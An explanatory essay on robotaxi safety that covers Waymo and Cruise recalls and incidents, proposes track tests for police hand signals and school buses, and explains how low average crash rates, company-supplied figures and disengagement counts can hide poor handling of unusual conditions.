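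Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that human drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually understand that they should stay behind the police. A robotaxi has to infer this from flashing lights and unusual driving. Hand signals create further difficulties because the vehicle may lose sight of the officer, the person giving directions may not be an officer, or an officer may wave the vehicle towards a freeway it isn't allowed to use.

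One of the November recalls concerns vehicles that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and the other concerns closed freeway lanes. Each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall still had no fix at that date. Waymo was temporarily keeping its vehicles off freeways to address the closed-lane problem.

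The hand-signal problem resembles an earlier one with school buses. Drivers in the United States must generally remain stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described vehicles that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then set off too early. The Cruise robotaxi also stopped, then moved off with a pedestrian underneath. A test that ends when the vehicle stops would have passed all of them. Testers should therefore keep the bus, officer or dummy in place for several minutes and fail any vehicle that moves before it should.

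A track test of police directions could use actors in uniform at a junction with working traffic lights. An actor playing an officer would hold the vehicle back while its light is green, walk out of its view behind a lorry, and return to wave it through. Testers would vary the uniform, the gestures, the lighting and the officer's position. They should also include someone who isn't playing an officer, because pranksters could easily stop a vehicle that obeys every raised hand.

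Texas announced new rules in June 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency workers. The rules require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). To check that crews can carry out a company's plan, an inspector could time a firefighter using its instructions to move a stopped robotaxi. Repeating the test with the phone network switched off would show whether the plan depends on the company answering a call.

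### How a low crash rate can hide poor degradation

Potter reports that, by Waymo's figures, its vehicles have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. If the figures are accurate, this is a large safety benefit, even given the events of 2026. A system can have a low crash rate and still degrade poorly, for several reasons.

A crash rate averages over all driving, most of which happens in ordinary conditions. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million kilometres everywhere. A robotaxi has 0.13 in ordinary conditions but five in unusual ones, which make up 1% of its driving. Its overall rate is:

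0.99 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 0.18

In this invented example, the robotaxi's overall rate is 82% below the human rate, even though the robotaxi is five times as dangerous as a person in unusual conditions. Waymo's vehicles may well be safer than people in unusual conditions too. The overall rate can't show whether they are, but separate rates for construction zones, floods and blackouts could, once there were enough kilometres of each.

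Many failures to degrade gracefully also don't cause crashes. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for five minutes may harm a patient without adding to its crash count. Stopping whenever the system is uncertain can even lower a company's crash count while blocking more streets for other road users.

Averages also don't show how failures are spread over time. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles gets stuck for 15 minutes once a year. If the stops are scattered at random, the average number of stuck vehicles at any moment is about 0.03, and people in the city would hardly notice. The annual total is the same if all the stops happen during one blackout, but then 1,000 vehicles are stuck together.

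A regulator therefore needs limits for both kinds of performance. A low crash rate is a good reason to let a service operate on the roads where the company measured it, but it is weak evidence that the service can handle an earthquake.

### What field data leave out

The 82% figure comes from Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the result. Any such comparison depends on finding human drivers who cover similar roads at similar times. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. The 82% figure also combines driving under several versions of the software.

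A company can also improve its average relative to human drivers by suspending service in difficult conditions, such as storms, while people keep driving. This doesn't change how its vehicles handle those conditions. Suspending service may be the right decision, but a fair comparison would then exclude human driving in the same conditions.

Incident reports can also omit important facts. Cruise's first two written reports to federal regulators, due one day and ten days after the crash, did not mention that its car had dragged the woman. The 30-day report included this fact. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time of the company's early meetings with regulators and reporters. Koopman attributes much of the damage Cruise eventually suffered to this lack of openness.

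The later investigation was far more detailed. According to Cruise, the law firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) observed that its report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The technical report was also heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. His own reconstruction relies on them, so it may be incomplete.

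Regulators sometimes learn about a problem from outsiders. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo and school buses after a media report of a single incident. Waymo later said that a software update had made its vehicles behave better around buses than human drivers do. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that school officials in Austin counted at least five illegal passes after the update. The school district had independent evidence, but few people can record every time a robotaxi blocks a lane or ignores a closure, and the UN's draft rules don't require a report of every dangerous stop.

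Disengagement counts can mislead as well. A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes control or the automated system hands control back. A low count might mean that the system rarely needs help, that the company tests on easy roads, or that its drivers intervene late. The operator in Tempe would not have noticed a reason to take control while she was watching her phone, so her inattention could have made the car's record look better until the crash. Counts from two companies are even harder to compare if one tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt and the other tells them to wait.

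Driverless vehicles have no test driver to disengage the system, so the nearest equivalent to a disengagement is a request for remote assistance. A raw count of these requests has the same weakness. A vehicle that makes few requests may be capable, or it may fail to detect when it needs help, as the Cruise robotaxi did.

For a blackout, more useful records would include the number of requests in each hour, how long the slowest 1% waited, and how many minutes vehicles spent stationary in live lanes. The company would also log every emergency vehicle it delayed. For construction zones, it would count the closures its vehicles handled correctly as well as those they entered. A regulator could then compare performance before and after a software update. To check that the records are complete, it could match a sample against fire-service logs, road cameras and reports from construction crews.
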